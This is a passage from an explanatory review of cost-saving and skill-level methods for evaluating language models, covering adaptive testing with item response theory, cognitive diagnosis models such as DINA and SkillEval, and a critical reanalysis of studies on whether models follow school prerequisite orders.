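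Li and colleagues report a saving of up to 90 per cent, and on HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, it is over 99 per cent. Much of this saving does not depend on adaptive selection, since 100 random items predict overall accuracy about as well as the adaptive test, and slightly better on three of the five benchmarks. The adaptive test has a clearer advantage in estimating ability, where it did better than the random items on four benchmarks and matched them on GSM8K, using fewer questions on all five.

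The stated precision also needs checking. A true standard error of 0.1 would give an average ability error of about 0.08, but the error on HellaSwag was twice that. Most of the excess came from Li and colleagues' use of different estimation methods for the short and full tests. When they used the same method for both, the HellaSwag error fell to 0.087, but the errors on WinoGrande and GSM8K stayed near 0.14. A test that stops at a reported standard error of 0.1 may therefore stop too early.

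*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to models still in training. The researchers calibrated two-parameter curves on 102 models, then tested successive snapshots of six others. On MMLU, their method, Fluid Benchmarking, gave steadier results than random sampling and predicted rank on a related benchmark more accurately, with one-fiftieth of the items.

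They also separated the effect of the ability scale from that of adaptive selection. With 100 random items scored by plain accuracy, the predicted rank on a related benchmark was off by 16.9 places on average. Using the ability scale on random items cut this to 10.6, and adaptive selection cut it further to 8.7. Adaptive selection made a bigger difference to how much results jumped from one snapshot to the next. That measure was 19.8 with plain accuracy, 17.8 with the ability scale on random items, and 6.1 with adaptive selection. The number of items needed for a fixed precision also changed during training, rising for one model from about 20 at the start to over 80 midway.

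### Continuous scores, medicine and safety

Summaries and translations usually receive a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends adaptive testing to such scores by treating the one-parameter curve as the expected score and assuming that scores vary most when the expected score is 0.5. The test concentrates on models whose order is still uncertain. Using 2 per cent of the items, it reached a rank correlation of 0.75 with the full evaluation, compared with 0.62 for a random sample of the same size. Leaving ties aside, these correlations correspond to about 88 and 81 per cent of pairs in the right order. The test classed half of all pairs as too close to call, twice as many as the full evaluation did, and ordered 99 per cent of the others correctly.

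*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,815 unpublished items from a Chinese examination for medical students. The 38 models answered an average of 37 items each in the adaptive test, and the resulting ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full set. The short test reportedly ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full one. That is surprisingly good, because many neighbouring models differed by only 0.01 or 0.02 and the test stopped at a standard error of about 0.3.

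In safety testing, "ability" means a tendency to respond safely. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. On five of them, the adaptive test reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark using 80 to 99.9 per cent fewer items, though random selection did just as well on one of the five, HarmBench. On the sixth, SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after 3,000. One reason may be that only 19 models were available to calibrate SafetyBench's 11,435 items.

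### What the short test reproduces

Most of these figures show that a short test gives nearly the same result as the long test it replaces. Balkır and colleagues say that their target is the ranking the full benchmark would produce, and that whether the benchmark measures real capabilities is a separate question.

An adaptive test can reproduce a model's overall score without measuring its separate skills. If 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 items test a particular skill, a model that loses that skill completely drops by at most one percentage point. ATLAS's average accuracy error was at least two points on every benchmark, so its predicted score could not reveal such a loss. The safety study's largest reduction in prompts has the same problem. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk. Six prompts were enough to rank the models with a correlation of 0.91, but they can cover at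 most six categories. An evaluator would learn roughly which models are safer overall, but almost nothing about how a given model handles the other 308 categories.

Fluid Benchmarking predicted models' ranks on a different benchmark, and Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.83 between their ability estimates and scores on open-ended medical questions. Both results suggest that an ability estimate reflects something broader than performance on the chosen items. But they concern overall ability in a field, and a model that ranks high overall could still have a serious gap in one topic.

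A compressed test can predict total scores well even when its assumptions about individual answers are wrong. Li and colleagues checked two earlier shortened benchmarks, TinyBenchmarks and MetaBench, with a statistic called RMSEA, which compares the observed patterns of answers with those the fitted curves predict. By convention, values above 0.10 mean poor fit. MetaBench's values ranged from 0.04 to 0.14, with poor fit on TruthfulQA, while TinyBenchmarks' values ranged from 364 to 647. Values that extreme suggest the fitting broke down, and Li and colleagues point out that it involved estimating up to 15 abilities per model from only 395 models. TinyBenchmarks still predicted overall accuracy about as well as 100 random items.

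ATLAS had fit values of 0.04 to 0.07, which count as good or acceptable. But Li and colleagues calculated them after removing the items that agreed least with the rest, which would tend to improve the fit.

### Items that the filter removes

Before calibration, ATLAS removes items whose results have a correlation below 0.1 with the models' total scores. The correlation is

r = (M<sub>1</sub> − M<sub>0</sub>) / s × √(p(1 − p))

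where M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>0</sub> are the average total scores of the models that passed and failed the item, s is the standard deviation of all total scores, and p is the share of models that passed. If half the models pass an item and s is 10 points, the models that pass must average at least 2 points more than the others for the item to stay.

An item that weaker models pass and stronger models fail has a negative correlation, so ATLAS always removes it. Such items may be the clearest evidence of a jagged profile, or they may have wrong answer keys, which cause strong models to be marked wrong for giving the right answer. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled items in random sets of 100 MMLU questions, but only 0.01 in the sets chosen by Fluid Benchmarking, which favours items with high discrimination. Because a faulty question and a sound one that strong models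 fail can both have a negative correlation, an evaluator interested in uneven abilities should have someone read the removed items, discard the faulty ones and report results on the others separately.

ATLAS also removes items that more than 95 per cent of models pass, because they do little to separate models. Up to 192 of the 3,853 models used for HellaSwag could have failed such an item. These items are the most likely to show any unexpected gaps a strong model has in easy material. The two filters and a check for items with almost no variation leave 5,600 of HellaSwag's 10,042 items, but 1,306 of GSM8K's 1,319.

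Adaptive selection has a similar effect even without a filter. Item D in the worked example provides almost no information about a model of ability 0.5, so the test would hardly ever select it. If the model did fail item D, its estimated ability would drop from 0.5 to about 0.02. A gap in one easy topic would count as evidence of lower general ability and reduce the model's predicted performance on every other item.

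### Calibration on older and weaker models

Item difficulties come from the models available for calibration. To test how well they carry over to newer models, Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of science questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. Under the strictest stopping rule, the average ability error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they chose the test models at random. Withholding every model from the Mixtral family raised the error only to 0.091, so age mattered more than family in this experiment. The error in predicted accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points in both cases. These increases are modest, but the models of late 2026 are much further from that calibration set in both age and ability.

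A model far stronger than the calibration models may fall outside the scale's useful range. Hofmann and colleagues note that every item no calibration model solved receives the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model will quickly reach those items, and the test has no way to rank them by difficulty. They recommend recalibrating regularly with new models.

The items are often too easy for the best models. In an analysis of 11 benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues found that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. They used only 12 models, so the exact values are uncertain. With a discrimination of 2, an item of difficulty 1 provides 0.07 units of information about a model of ability 3, whereas an item of difficulty 3 provides 1 unit. The tester would need 14 times as many of the easier items for the same precision.

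The medical test had the same limitation. Zheng and colleagues estimated its item difficulties from the answers of more than 40,000 students. Its hardest item had a difficulty of 1.44, but the strongest models had abilities above 2, so OpenAI's o1 needed 73 items, while the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 23.

Leaked items also distort the scale. If a new model has seen a question of difficulty 2 in training, the test treats its right answer as evidence of high ability and moves to harder questions. Adaptive tests also reuse the most informative items. Balkır and colleagues warn that developers could train their models on the items the test is most likely to choose.

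### The same question in another language

Translating an item should leave its content unchanged, so comparing its difficulty across languages helps check whether that difficulty comes from the content. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 small and medium-sized models on translated questions from two benchmarks and calibrated the items separately in each language. For mathematics problems in 11 languages, the average rank correlation between pairs of languages was about 0.5 for difficulty but only 0.1 for discrimination.

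They then compared each item's difficulty with that of its English version, after allowing for some languages being harder overall. Difficulty shifted significantly for 48.3 per cent of the mathematics items and 31.8 per cent of the items in a multilingual version of MMLU. For Swahili, the figures were 63 and 69 per cent. Among the items that shifted, the chance of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points on average.

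This is a problem for adaptive tests, because an item's information depends on the square of its discrimination, the property that carried over least. On the multilingual MMLU, Dhar and colleagues selected informative items in one language and used them to rank models in another. Rankings based on one-parameter curves had a median correlation of 0.88 with the full results, compared with 0.78 for two-parameter curves and 0.73 for three-parameter curves. An evaluator who moves a test to a new language should recalibrate it there, or at least use the one-parameter curve and check the items for shifts in difficulty.

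### Making the test cover the whole subject

An adaptive test that chooses items only by how informative they are may draw most of them from a few topics. *Content balancing* prevents this by setting a quota for each topic. Before each question, the tester finds the topic furthest below its quota and chooses the most informative item within it. Li and colleagues recommend this for shortened benchmarks. It makes the test somewhat less efficient, because the most informative item overall may be in another topic.

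Balancing topics makes the overall score more representative, but doesn't turn it into a skill profile. A 40-item test split evenly across eight topics has five items per topic. A model that answers all five correctly could still have a true success rate as low as 55 per cent on that topic (at 95 per cent confidence).

Quotas also don't ensure that a strong model faces easy questions. Zheng and colleagues warn that language models may answer complex medical questions correctly but lack basic knowledge that matters for patient safety. They propose a set of safety and fundamentals questions that every model must answer, however high its ability estimate. Some failures on these questions would end the assessment.

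Evaluators could get more detail from a separate ability scale for each topic, but adaptive testing would then save fewer questions. Li and colleagues tried this with the subjects in MMLU. In anatomy, a standard error limit of 0.1 required 100 of the 113 available questions. A limit of 0.3 required only about 20, but the average error in the ability estimate rose from 0.099 to 0.235. At 20 questions each, MMLU's 57 subjects would take more than 1,100 questions, and the result for anatomy would still be a single number.

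## Diagnosing many skills without a fixed order

Measuring ability on a separate scale for each topic takes a lot of questions, partly because each question counts towards only one topic. *Cognitive diagnosis models*, another family of methods from educational testing, let one question provide evidence about several skills. Like knowledge space theory, they produce a profile of mastered skills, but they don't require any skill to be a prerequisite for another.

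### The Q-matrix and the DINA model

A *Q-matrix* is a table stating which skills each item requires. For three of the skills in the sales-table example, it might look like this:

| Item | Arithmetic (a) | Reading a table (b) | Percentages (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 340 and 275 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the sales figure for 2024 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Work out 15 per cent of 80 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Work out the percentage rise in sales from 2023 to 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

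The basic cognitive diagnosis model is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". It assumes that a test-taker needs every skill in an item's row. Let α<sub>k</sub> be 1 if the test-taker has skill k and 0 otherwise, and let q<sub>jk</sub> be the table's entry for item j and skill k. The product

ξ<sub>j</sub> = ∏<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub><sup>q<sub>jk</sub></sup>

is 1 if the test-taker has all the required skills and 0 if any is missing (0<sup>0</sup> counts as 1). With slip rate β<sub>j</sub> and guess rate η<sub>j</sub>, the chance of a right answer is

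P(right) = (1 − β<sub>j</sub>)<sup>ξ<sub>j</sub></sup> × η<sub>j</sub><sup>1 − ξ<sub>j</sub></sup>

Someone with two of three required skills therefore has no better chance than someone with none.

When an item needs several skills, a right answer gives more information about each skill than a wrong one. Suppose an item needs table reading and percentages, a language model has each skill with an independent probability of 0.5, and both error rates are 0.1. A right answer raises the probability of each skill to 0.83. A wrong answer lowers it only to 0.36, because the other skill may be missing instead.

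### Prerequisites as forbidden patterns

Five skills can form 32 patterns of mastery, and DINA in its usual form allows all of them. The prerequisite graph for the sales-table example allows only eight, so adding it to DINA rules out the other 24. *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* (2024) describes the attribute hierarchy method, which restricts cognitive diagnosis in this way.

Stefanutti and colleagues show that the same eight states can arise without ruling out any skill pattern, if the evaluator writes the prerequisites into the Q-matrix. The percentages item then also requires arithmetic, and the item on growth over several rows requires all five skills. Each of the 32 patterns now leads to one of eight sets of right answers, but some patterns have become indistinguishable. Eight of them lead to a right answer only on table reading, because a model without arithmetic fails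 the remaining items whatever other skills it has.

If every pattern of skills is possible, a DINA test can identify them all only if each skill has an item that requires that skill alone. Such items are hard to write for percentages, since most percentage questions involve some arithmetic. According to Heller, Stefanutti and colleagues (2016), in an erratum to their earlier paper, the other remedy is to restrict the possible patterns.

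The earlier paper, *On the Link between Cognitive Diagnostic Models and Knowledge Space Theory* (2015), proves that one version of DINA is equivalent to the basic local independence model with skills added. This version has several Q-matrices, each for a different way of solving the items. Both models can therefore represent more than one method, such as working out a percentage by hand or writing a program.

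### The price of allowing every pattern

In the earlier adaptive test, a model answered questions on percentages and table reading correctly and one on percentage change incorrectly. With error rates of 0.1 and all permitted patterns equally likely at first, the same three answers lead to different conclusions depending on whether the evaluator uses the graph:

| Probability of | Eight patterns (graph) | All 32 patterns |
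|---|---|---|
| a: arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| b: reading a table | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| c: percentages | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| d: percentage change | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| e: growth over several rows | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| exactly a, b and c | 0.63 | 0.18 |

Without the graph, the evaluator has learned nothing about arithmetic or growth over several rows and has to test both. The extra testing can reveal a model that can handle percentages and read tables but can't do arithmetic, a pattern the graph rules out.

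The number of patterns also becomes a problem, because describing how common each one is takes 2<sup>K</sup> − 1 parameters for K skills, or about 268 million for 28 skills. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) discusses two ways to reduce this number. Treating the skills as independent leaves only K parameters, but then evidence about one skill can't be used to estimate the others. A *higher-order* DINA model instead assumes a general ability that, when higher, makes each skill more likely. Success on percentages then makes mastery of arithmetic more likely, but not certain.

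### Expert labels in finance and medicine

Experts have traditionally built Q-matrices by hand, and Tamboli and colleagues call this step the main barrier to using cognitive diagnosis at scale. Two studies of language models show that careful labelling isn't enough if there are few questions for each skill.

Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, tested 30 models on 70 concepts from China's accountancy examination, with three expert-written questions per concept. They counted a concept as mastered if a model's estimated mastery of it was above 0.9. GLM4 mastered 40 concepts with an overall accuracy of 63 per cent, while a version of Doubao mastered 34 with an accuracy of 84 per cent. The count of mastered concepts doesn't show how well a model did on the rest. If both models were almost always right on the concepts they had mastered, Doubao averaged about 69 per cent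 on the others and GLM4 about 14 per cent.

Three questions are also a small sample. A model that can answer 60 per cent of all possible questions on a concept has a 22 per cent chance of answering all three correctly. Kuang and colleagues report that their method predicts answers with 94 per cent accuracy, but they measured this on the same answers they used to fit the method.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine*, diagnosed 41 models in 22 medical fields using 2,809 questions, though neuroscience and radiology had only three questions each. Most models received credit for 20 fields. Even the smallest, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), received credit for at least 17. No model received credit for liver disorders or for the field that combines ECGs, hypertension and lipids, although the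 best model answered about 91 per cent of all questions correctly. Such similar profiles barely help anyone choose a model, and the failures in those two fields may reflect the labels or the classification method rather than real gaps.

### Learning the Q-matrix from text and answers

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, automated most of the labelling. They used results from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Removing models and items with success rates below 5 per cent left 2,765 models and 903 of the 1,324 items.

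Their method first uses a program to group questions with similar text and solutions. This produced 28 groups, each initially standing for one skill. An algorithm then uses the models' answers to revise the Q-matrix while estimating the models' skills and the slip and guess rates. Each entry in the initial Q-matrix has a 90 per cent prior probability of being right, so strong evidence from the answers can overturn it.

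Some of the algorithm's revisions make sense. The first stage had tagged a question about the shortest distance from a point to a curve as "range of functions", and the algorithm added "solve equations", which the solution requires. But it also tagged a question about summing the odd numbers between 500 and 700 as "game theory", which Liu and colleagues describe as noise.

The fitted guess rate averaged 0.15. Models with every required skill answered correctly 53 per cent of the time on average, so "mastery" here means solving about half the problems. At these average rates, a right answer multiplies the odds that a model has the skills by 3.5, and a wrong answer divides them by 1.8. In ALEKS, the factors are about 35 and 5.

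Liu and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true skills. One set-up resembled the real data, with 30 skills, 1,000 items and success rates of 70 per cent with the required skills and 30 per cent without. The method got about 98 per cent of individual skills right but only 51 to 61 per cent of complete profiles. A complete profile is correct only if all 30 verdicts are, and if each verdict is independent and 98.2 per cent reliable, that happens only 58 per cent of the time. Real answers may also depart from DINA in ways these simulations did not include.

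Liu and colleagues cite a theorem that the estimates approach the truth as the data grow. The theorem assumes that every pattern of skills occurs among the test-takers, but 2,765 models can have only a tiny fraction of the 268 million possible patterns. The assumption would also fail if any of the 28 skills were a strict prerequisite for another, since some patterns would then never occur.

Models' average mastery had a rank correlation of 0.96 with their plain accuracy, so any new information in the profiles is in the differences between skills. For example, models built on DeepSeek averaged 0.58 on common divisors and multiples but 0.20 on vector operations. Models built on Qwen scored more evenly across skills, mostly between 0.55 and 0.75.

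### One hundred skills across five benchmarks

*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the answers of 3,811 language models to 9,523 items from MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about short stories) and IFEval (following precise instructions). GPT-4o-mini listed the skills each item needs, and a clustering program merged these 13,276 phrases into 100 skills. SkillEval scores each language model between 0 and 1 on every skill. A neural network then predicts a model's answer to an item from the model's scores on the required skills and from the item's estimated difficulty.

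The profiles are stable. When Arda and colleagues retrained the system from different random starting points, the estimates for each skill had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. For a similar system without named skills, the correlation was about zero, and it rose to at most 0.43 after they aligned the results as well as possible.

Stable skill estimates can still measure something other than the named skill. Three annotators checked 780 skill-question pairs, and a majority accepted 652 (83.6 per cent). At that rate, a question with two listed skills has a 30 per cent chance of at least one wrong label, if the errors are independent. The annotators judged only whether each question required the listed skill and did not check for missing skills. The skill named "quadratic formula" covers 451 questions, including one about the largest value of (a + b)/a for given ranges of a and b,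 which doesn't need the formula.

Missing and superfluous labels cause different errors:

- If the Q-matrix wrongly lists geometry for an algebra question, a failure counts as evidence against the model's geometry. A model that passes without knowing any geometry appears to have guessed.
- If the Q-matrix omits a skill that the question needs, models fail for lack of it, and the diagnosis treats their failures as slips or as weakness in the listed skills.

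The labels also depend on whether the labeller sees a solution. When Arda and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini the reference solutions to 2,470 items, it named rather different skills than it did without them. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap in wording between lists made with and without solutions was 0.37, compared with 0.73 between two runs without solutions.

Like DINA, SkillEval also assumes that having more of a skill never makes a right answer less likely. This may not hold for language models. A model that has learned to write programs might write a faulty one for a sum that it used to do correctly without one. The diagnosis could only record this as a slip or as weaker arithmetic. One IFEval item was labelled as requiring two skills, keeping to a word count and adapting dialogue into Urdu. Models with only the word-count skill passed it 97 per cent of the time, and models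 with both skills 93 per cent. A gap that small on one item is weak evidence against the assumption, but SkillEval could not have represented it even if it were real.

### Why scores come before profiles

Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval on 3,048 models and tested it on 200 others to see how quickly it could assess a new model. The adaptive version chose questions whose outcome was uncertain and preferred those that needed several skills.

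| Answers from the new model | Score error, random questions | Score error, adaptive | Profile agreement, random questions | Profile agreement, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.329 | 0.417 |
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.451 | 0.532 |
| 500 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.570 | 0.655 |

The score error is the average gap between predicted and actual benchmark scores, so 0.061 means 6.1 percentage points. Twenty adaptive questions predicted scores as accurately as 100 random ones. Profile agreement measures how closely skill estimates based on answers to the questions asked match estimates based on all 7,618 available answers. It is calculated as the correlation across models for each skill, averaged over the 100 skills. After 100 adaptive questions, it was still only 0.53.

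Overall scores are easier to recover than individual skills because they are averages. Suppose a benchmark weights 20 skills equally and the estimate for each is typically off by 0.2. If the errors are independent, the average is typically off by only 0.2/√20, or about 0.045, though the individual skill estimates are no more accurate.

Prior knowledge also helps more with predicting scores than with diagnosing individual skills. SkillEval starts from the average profile of earlier models, which by itself predicts benchmark scores to within 9.5 points. It also takes into account which skills tend to go together, so a few answers can show whether a new model is generally strong or weak. Finding an unusual gap takes questions on that skill. Items require an average of 1.5 of the 100 skills, so 100 typical items would test each skill only once or twice. About a third of the skills have fewer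 than ten items in the collection, and misdiagnosing one of these skills barely affects a predicted benchmark score.

Even a full skill profile may add little to ordinary accuracy scores. Arda and colleagues tested whether a model's estimated mastery of a skill predicted its accuracy on new items that require that skill. The correlation was 0.35 after controlling for the model's overall accuracy, 0.135 after controlling for its accuracy on each of the five benchmarks, and 0.021 after controlling for its accuracy on 38 subtasks. An evaluator who already has the 38 subtask scores would therefore learn almost nothing more about accuracy on new items from the estimates for the 100 skills.

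The profile is also a poor predictor of which questions a particular model will pass. Given one question that a new model passes and one that it fails, SkillEval gives the passed question a higher probability of being passed 68 per cent of the time without using any of the model's answers. With all 7,618 answers, this rises to 69 per cent.

### Small models that succeed where the strongest fails

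On 723 of 1,905 test items (38.0 per cent), the strongest single model, with 78 billion parameters, failed while at least one model with 13 billion or fewer answered correctly. Arda and colleagues present this as an opportunity to choose a model for each question. It could also look like striking evidence of jagged profiles.

Chance could produce most of this result. The strongest model failed 732 items, and at least one small model solved each of these except nine mathematics problems. If 20 models guess independently on a question with four options, the chance that at least one is right is 99.7 per cent. A collection of 3,811 models very probably contains hundreds of small ones, though many are variants of one another and would not guess independently. Blind guessing rarely solves an open-ended mathematics problem, but even a very low success rate would be enough. If 1,000 independent models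 each had a 0.3 per cent chance of solving a problem, at least one would succeed 95 per cent of the time, which is about the share observed.

A fairer test is to choose the model before seeing the answers, since nobody can predict a lucky guess. SkillEval sent each question to the model with the highest predicted chance of success and got 65.7 per cent right, about 4 points more than the strongest single model's 61.6 per cent, but far short of a 38-point gain.

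More than half of the gain came from mathematics, where the strongest model overall got only 37.5 per cent and the model that came first on a single ability scale got 53 per cent. With hindsight, using that model for MATH and GPQA and the strongest model for everything else would give 64.1 per cent overall. The models have different strengths, but choosing between two models by benchmark would capture most of the benefit.

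The method did worse on unfamiliar skills. When Arda and colleagues withheld MuSR and IFEval from training, SkillEval's choices on IFEval were right 41.0 per cent of the time, compared with 43.7 per cent for choosing models at random. Withholding them left 15 of the 100 skills with no training items, though most IFEval items needed only skills that had some.

### Skills that imply other skills

Although SkillEval doesn't assume any order among skills, its profiles contain signs of one. In an exploratory analysis, Arda and colleagues counted a skill as mastered if SkillEval's estimate of the model's accuracy on that skill's items was above 50%. Of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, but those 52 were a minority of the 167 models that had mastered the divisibility rules.

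They drew a link from skill A to skill B if the share of models with B that also had A was more than 0.3 higher than the share of models with A that also had B, and if the odds of having A were more than ten times as high among models with B as among models without it. After they removed some redundant links, 304 remained, connecting 86 of the 100 skills. For the median link, 87 per cent of the models with the later skill also had the earlier one, so crediting models with the earlier skill because they had the later one would be wrong for 13 per cent of them.

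Rule-outs are wrong much less often in the dice example, mainly because the later skill is rare. Only 3 of the 3,644 models without the divisibility skill had mastered dice rolls. But 98.6 per cent of all the models lacked the dice skill, so an evaluator could have assumed its absence without testing divisibility.

When Arda and colleagues shuffled each skill's results among the models, they found at most 51 links, compared with 1,031 in the real profiles before removing redundant ones. Chance therefore doesn't explain the links, but differences in overall ability might, because shuffling also removes those differences. If strong models tend to have both common and rare skills while weak models have only the common ones, many links will appear even if no skill depends on another.

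Individual links also depend on the mastery cut-off and the model family. Arda and colleagues repeated the analysis with mastery cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6, and only 29 direct links appeared at all three cut-offs. They then looked for links separately in five model families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. For any two families, only 9 to 31 per cent of the links found in either appeared in both. An evaluator who wants to use a link to skip questions should first check that it holds for the family being tested.

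## Whether language models respect prerequisite order

SkillEval's links between skills came from the models' own results. Cui and colleagues instead took a prerequisite graph that experts had drawn up for schools and checked whether eight language models' results fit it. They conclude that the models break the prerequisite order far more often than students do. They may be right, but the source of the student figure they use for comparison is unclear, and careless errors could explain much of the models' departure from the order.

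### A school graph and 4,118 questions

The questions come from a Chinese online mathematics platform. The students were third-graders, according to *A Unified LLM-Adaptable Framework for Cold-Start Cognitive Diagnosis* (2025). *Advancing Personalized Learning Analysis* (2025) reports 18,066 students and 5,549,635 answers to 7,652 questions, or about 307 answers per student. Cui and colleagues removed duplicates and questions with pictures, then gave the models English translations of the remaining 4,118 questions.

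The graph represents New York State's mathematics standards as 480 concepts and the dependencies among them. GPT-4.1 mini labelled each question with the concepts it requires, usually only one. Question p counts as a prerequisite of question q if every concept in p is a prerequisite of some concept in q. Questions have an average of 16.4 prerequisite questions. Experts based the dependencies between concepts on how mathematics is built up and taught, so the study tests whether language models that answer a question correctly also answer its prerequisites correctly.

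A test-taker's state K is simply the set of questions answered correctly, with no allowance for slips or guesses. For each question q in K, the *prerequisite satisfaction ratio* is the share of its prerequisites, Pre(q), that the test-taker also got right:

ratio for q = |Pre(q) ∩ K| / |Pre(q)|

If a model solves a question and passes three of its four prerequisites, it scores 0.75 on that question. The overall ratio can weight every prerequisite link equally (the micro version) or average the scores of the individual questions (the macro version). Both versions equal 1 when the model passes every prerequisite of every question it solves.

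### How much a later success reveals

A high ratio is not impressive in itself, because a model that answers 90 per cent of all questions correctly will pass about 90 per cent of any set of prerequisites. If success on one question revealed nothing about another, and prerequisites were of average difficulty, the ratio would equal the accuracy. A fairer measure is how much of the remaining room the ratio fills:

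gain over chance = (ratio − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 this is (0.849 − 0.840) / 0.160, or about 0.06. The table uses the micro ratio. The last column gives the share of correct answers for which the test-taker had passed every prerequisite.

| Test-taker | Accuracy | Ratio | Gain over chance | All prerequisites passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.796 | 0.936 | 0.69 | 72.7% |
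| Qwen3-80B | 0.925 | 0.939 | 0.19 | 48.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.08 | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.849 | 0.862 | 0.09 | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.06 | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.771 | 0.828 | 0.25 | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.716 | 0.790 | 0.26 | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.559 | 0.638 | 0.18 | 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.217 | 0.299 | 0.10 | 8.2% |

Taken at face value, these figures are stronger evidence against inferred credit than the raw ratios. An evaluator who credited Sonnet 4.6 with a question because it had solved a later one would be wrong 15.1 per cent of the time, compared with 16.0 per cent for questions picked at random, so using the graph barely reduces the error. For students, it cuts the error from 20.4 to 6.4 per cent.

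However, a model whose skills are in order can still have a gain near zero. A model that has every skill in the graph but slips at random on 7.5 per cent of questions would have an accuracy and a ratio of 0.925, so its gain would be zero. It would pass all of 16 prerequisites only 29 per cent of the time (0.925<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.29). Cui and colleagues took only one answer to each question from each model, so a slip looks the same as a missing skill in their data.

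### Where the students' figure comes from

The students' 0.69 stands out in the table, but Cui and colleagues don't state how they calculated the ratio behind it. The two likely methods both favour the students.

They may have computed it student by student. A student who answered 307 of the 7,652 questions, about 4 per cent, would have seen on average fewer than one of the 16 prerequisites of a typical question if students met questions at random. Lessons probably group related questions, so the real number is likely to be higher, but passing every prerequisite one has attempted is still much easier than passing all 16, as the models had to. Pooling students also raises the ratio a little, because strong students tend to pass both questions of a pair and weak students tend to fail both. Cui and colleagues report accuracies of 0.64, 0.80 and 0.89 for three ability groups that together cover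 90 per cent of the students, and differences of that size would raise the ratio from 0.80 to only about 0.81.

The more serious possibility is that Cui and colleagues calculated the ratio from a majority state, which contains every question that the group answered correctly more than half the time. They used such states for a different test in the same study. Suppose students get 82 per cent of answers right on 94 questions out of 100, and 40 per cent right on the other six. Their average accuracy is about 0.795, but the majority state contains 94 of the 100 questions. Even if the questions were unrelated, the ratio would be about 0.94 and the apparent gain over chance about 0.71, almost exactly the students' published results.

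The published distribution of ratios fits the majority method better, though this isn't proof. Fewer than 0.01 per cent of the students' ratios were below 0.2, whereas a student who attempted one prerequisite and failed it would score 0. Until someone recomputes the students' ratio and compares it with their accuracy on the same basis, the gap between 0.69 and 0.06 is weak evidence that people respect the order and models don't.

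### Labels, hard prerequisites and odd failures

Errors in the concept labels are a less damaging objection. When Cui and colleagues checked 400 questions by hand, 317 of the labels (79.3 per cent) were right. A link depends on the labels of two questions, and at that rate both are right only 63 per cent of the time if errors are independent. Wrong links pull the ratio towards plain accuracy, but for students as well as models. When Cui and colleagues repeated the analysis on the questions with verified labels, the share of correct answers with every prerequisite passed rose to 81.6 per cent for students and 55.7 per cent for Qwen3-80B, so the gap stayed about as wide as before.

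A defensible label can still produce a misleading prerequisite. One question asks how many trees can stand along a 24-metre road, one every four metres, with none at either end. GPT-4.1 mini labelled it with a standard about measuring an object by laying copies of a shorter one end to end. This kind of measuring is an early skill, but the question is easy to get wrong (the answer is five, not six or seven). The label makes the question a prerequisite for later questions on length, some of which may well be easier.

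The results show a sign of this. The macro ratios for GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B, 0.832 and 0.817, are below their overall accuracies. When these models solved a question, they did worse on its prerequisites than on questions in general. The most likely explanation is that many supposed prerequisites are harder than average for them. If so, the ratios should be compared with each test-taker's accuracy on the prerequisite questions, which Cui and colleagues don't report, rather than with overall accuracy.

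Some failures may not be about mathematics. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) generated problems directly from American school standards, and GPT-4o, a much older model than Sonnet 4.6, answered 98 per cent of the third-grade questions correctly. Sonnet 4.6's score of only 84 per cent on a set that third-graders work through is therefore odd. The platform's questions may be harder than the ordinary curriculum, or the translation, wording or answer key may be at fault. Most of the eight models were also old by the time the study appeared, and they include none of the strongest models of late 2026.

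The results in *MathCAMPS* show that the order of school grades is a poor guide to which questions are hard for models. All 22 models in its table did better on sixth-grade questions than on fifth-grade ones, with average scores of 78 and 59 per cent. This does not necessarily violate a prerequisite, since the two grades cover different topics. But an evaluator who assumed that each grade required the one before it, and set a pass mark of 70 per cent, would have wrongly concluded that many models could not do sixth-grade mathematics.

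### Reminders and overlapping states

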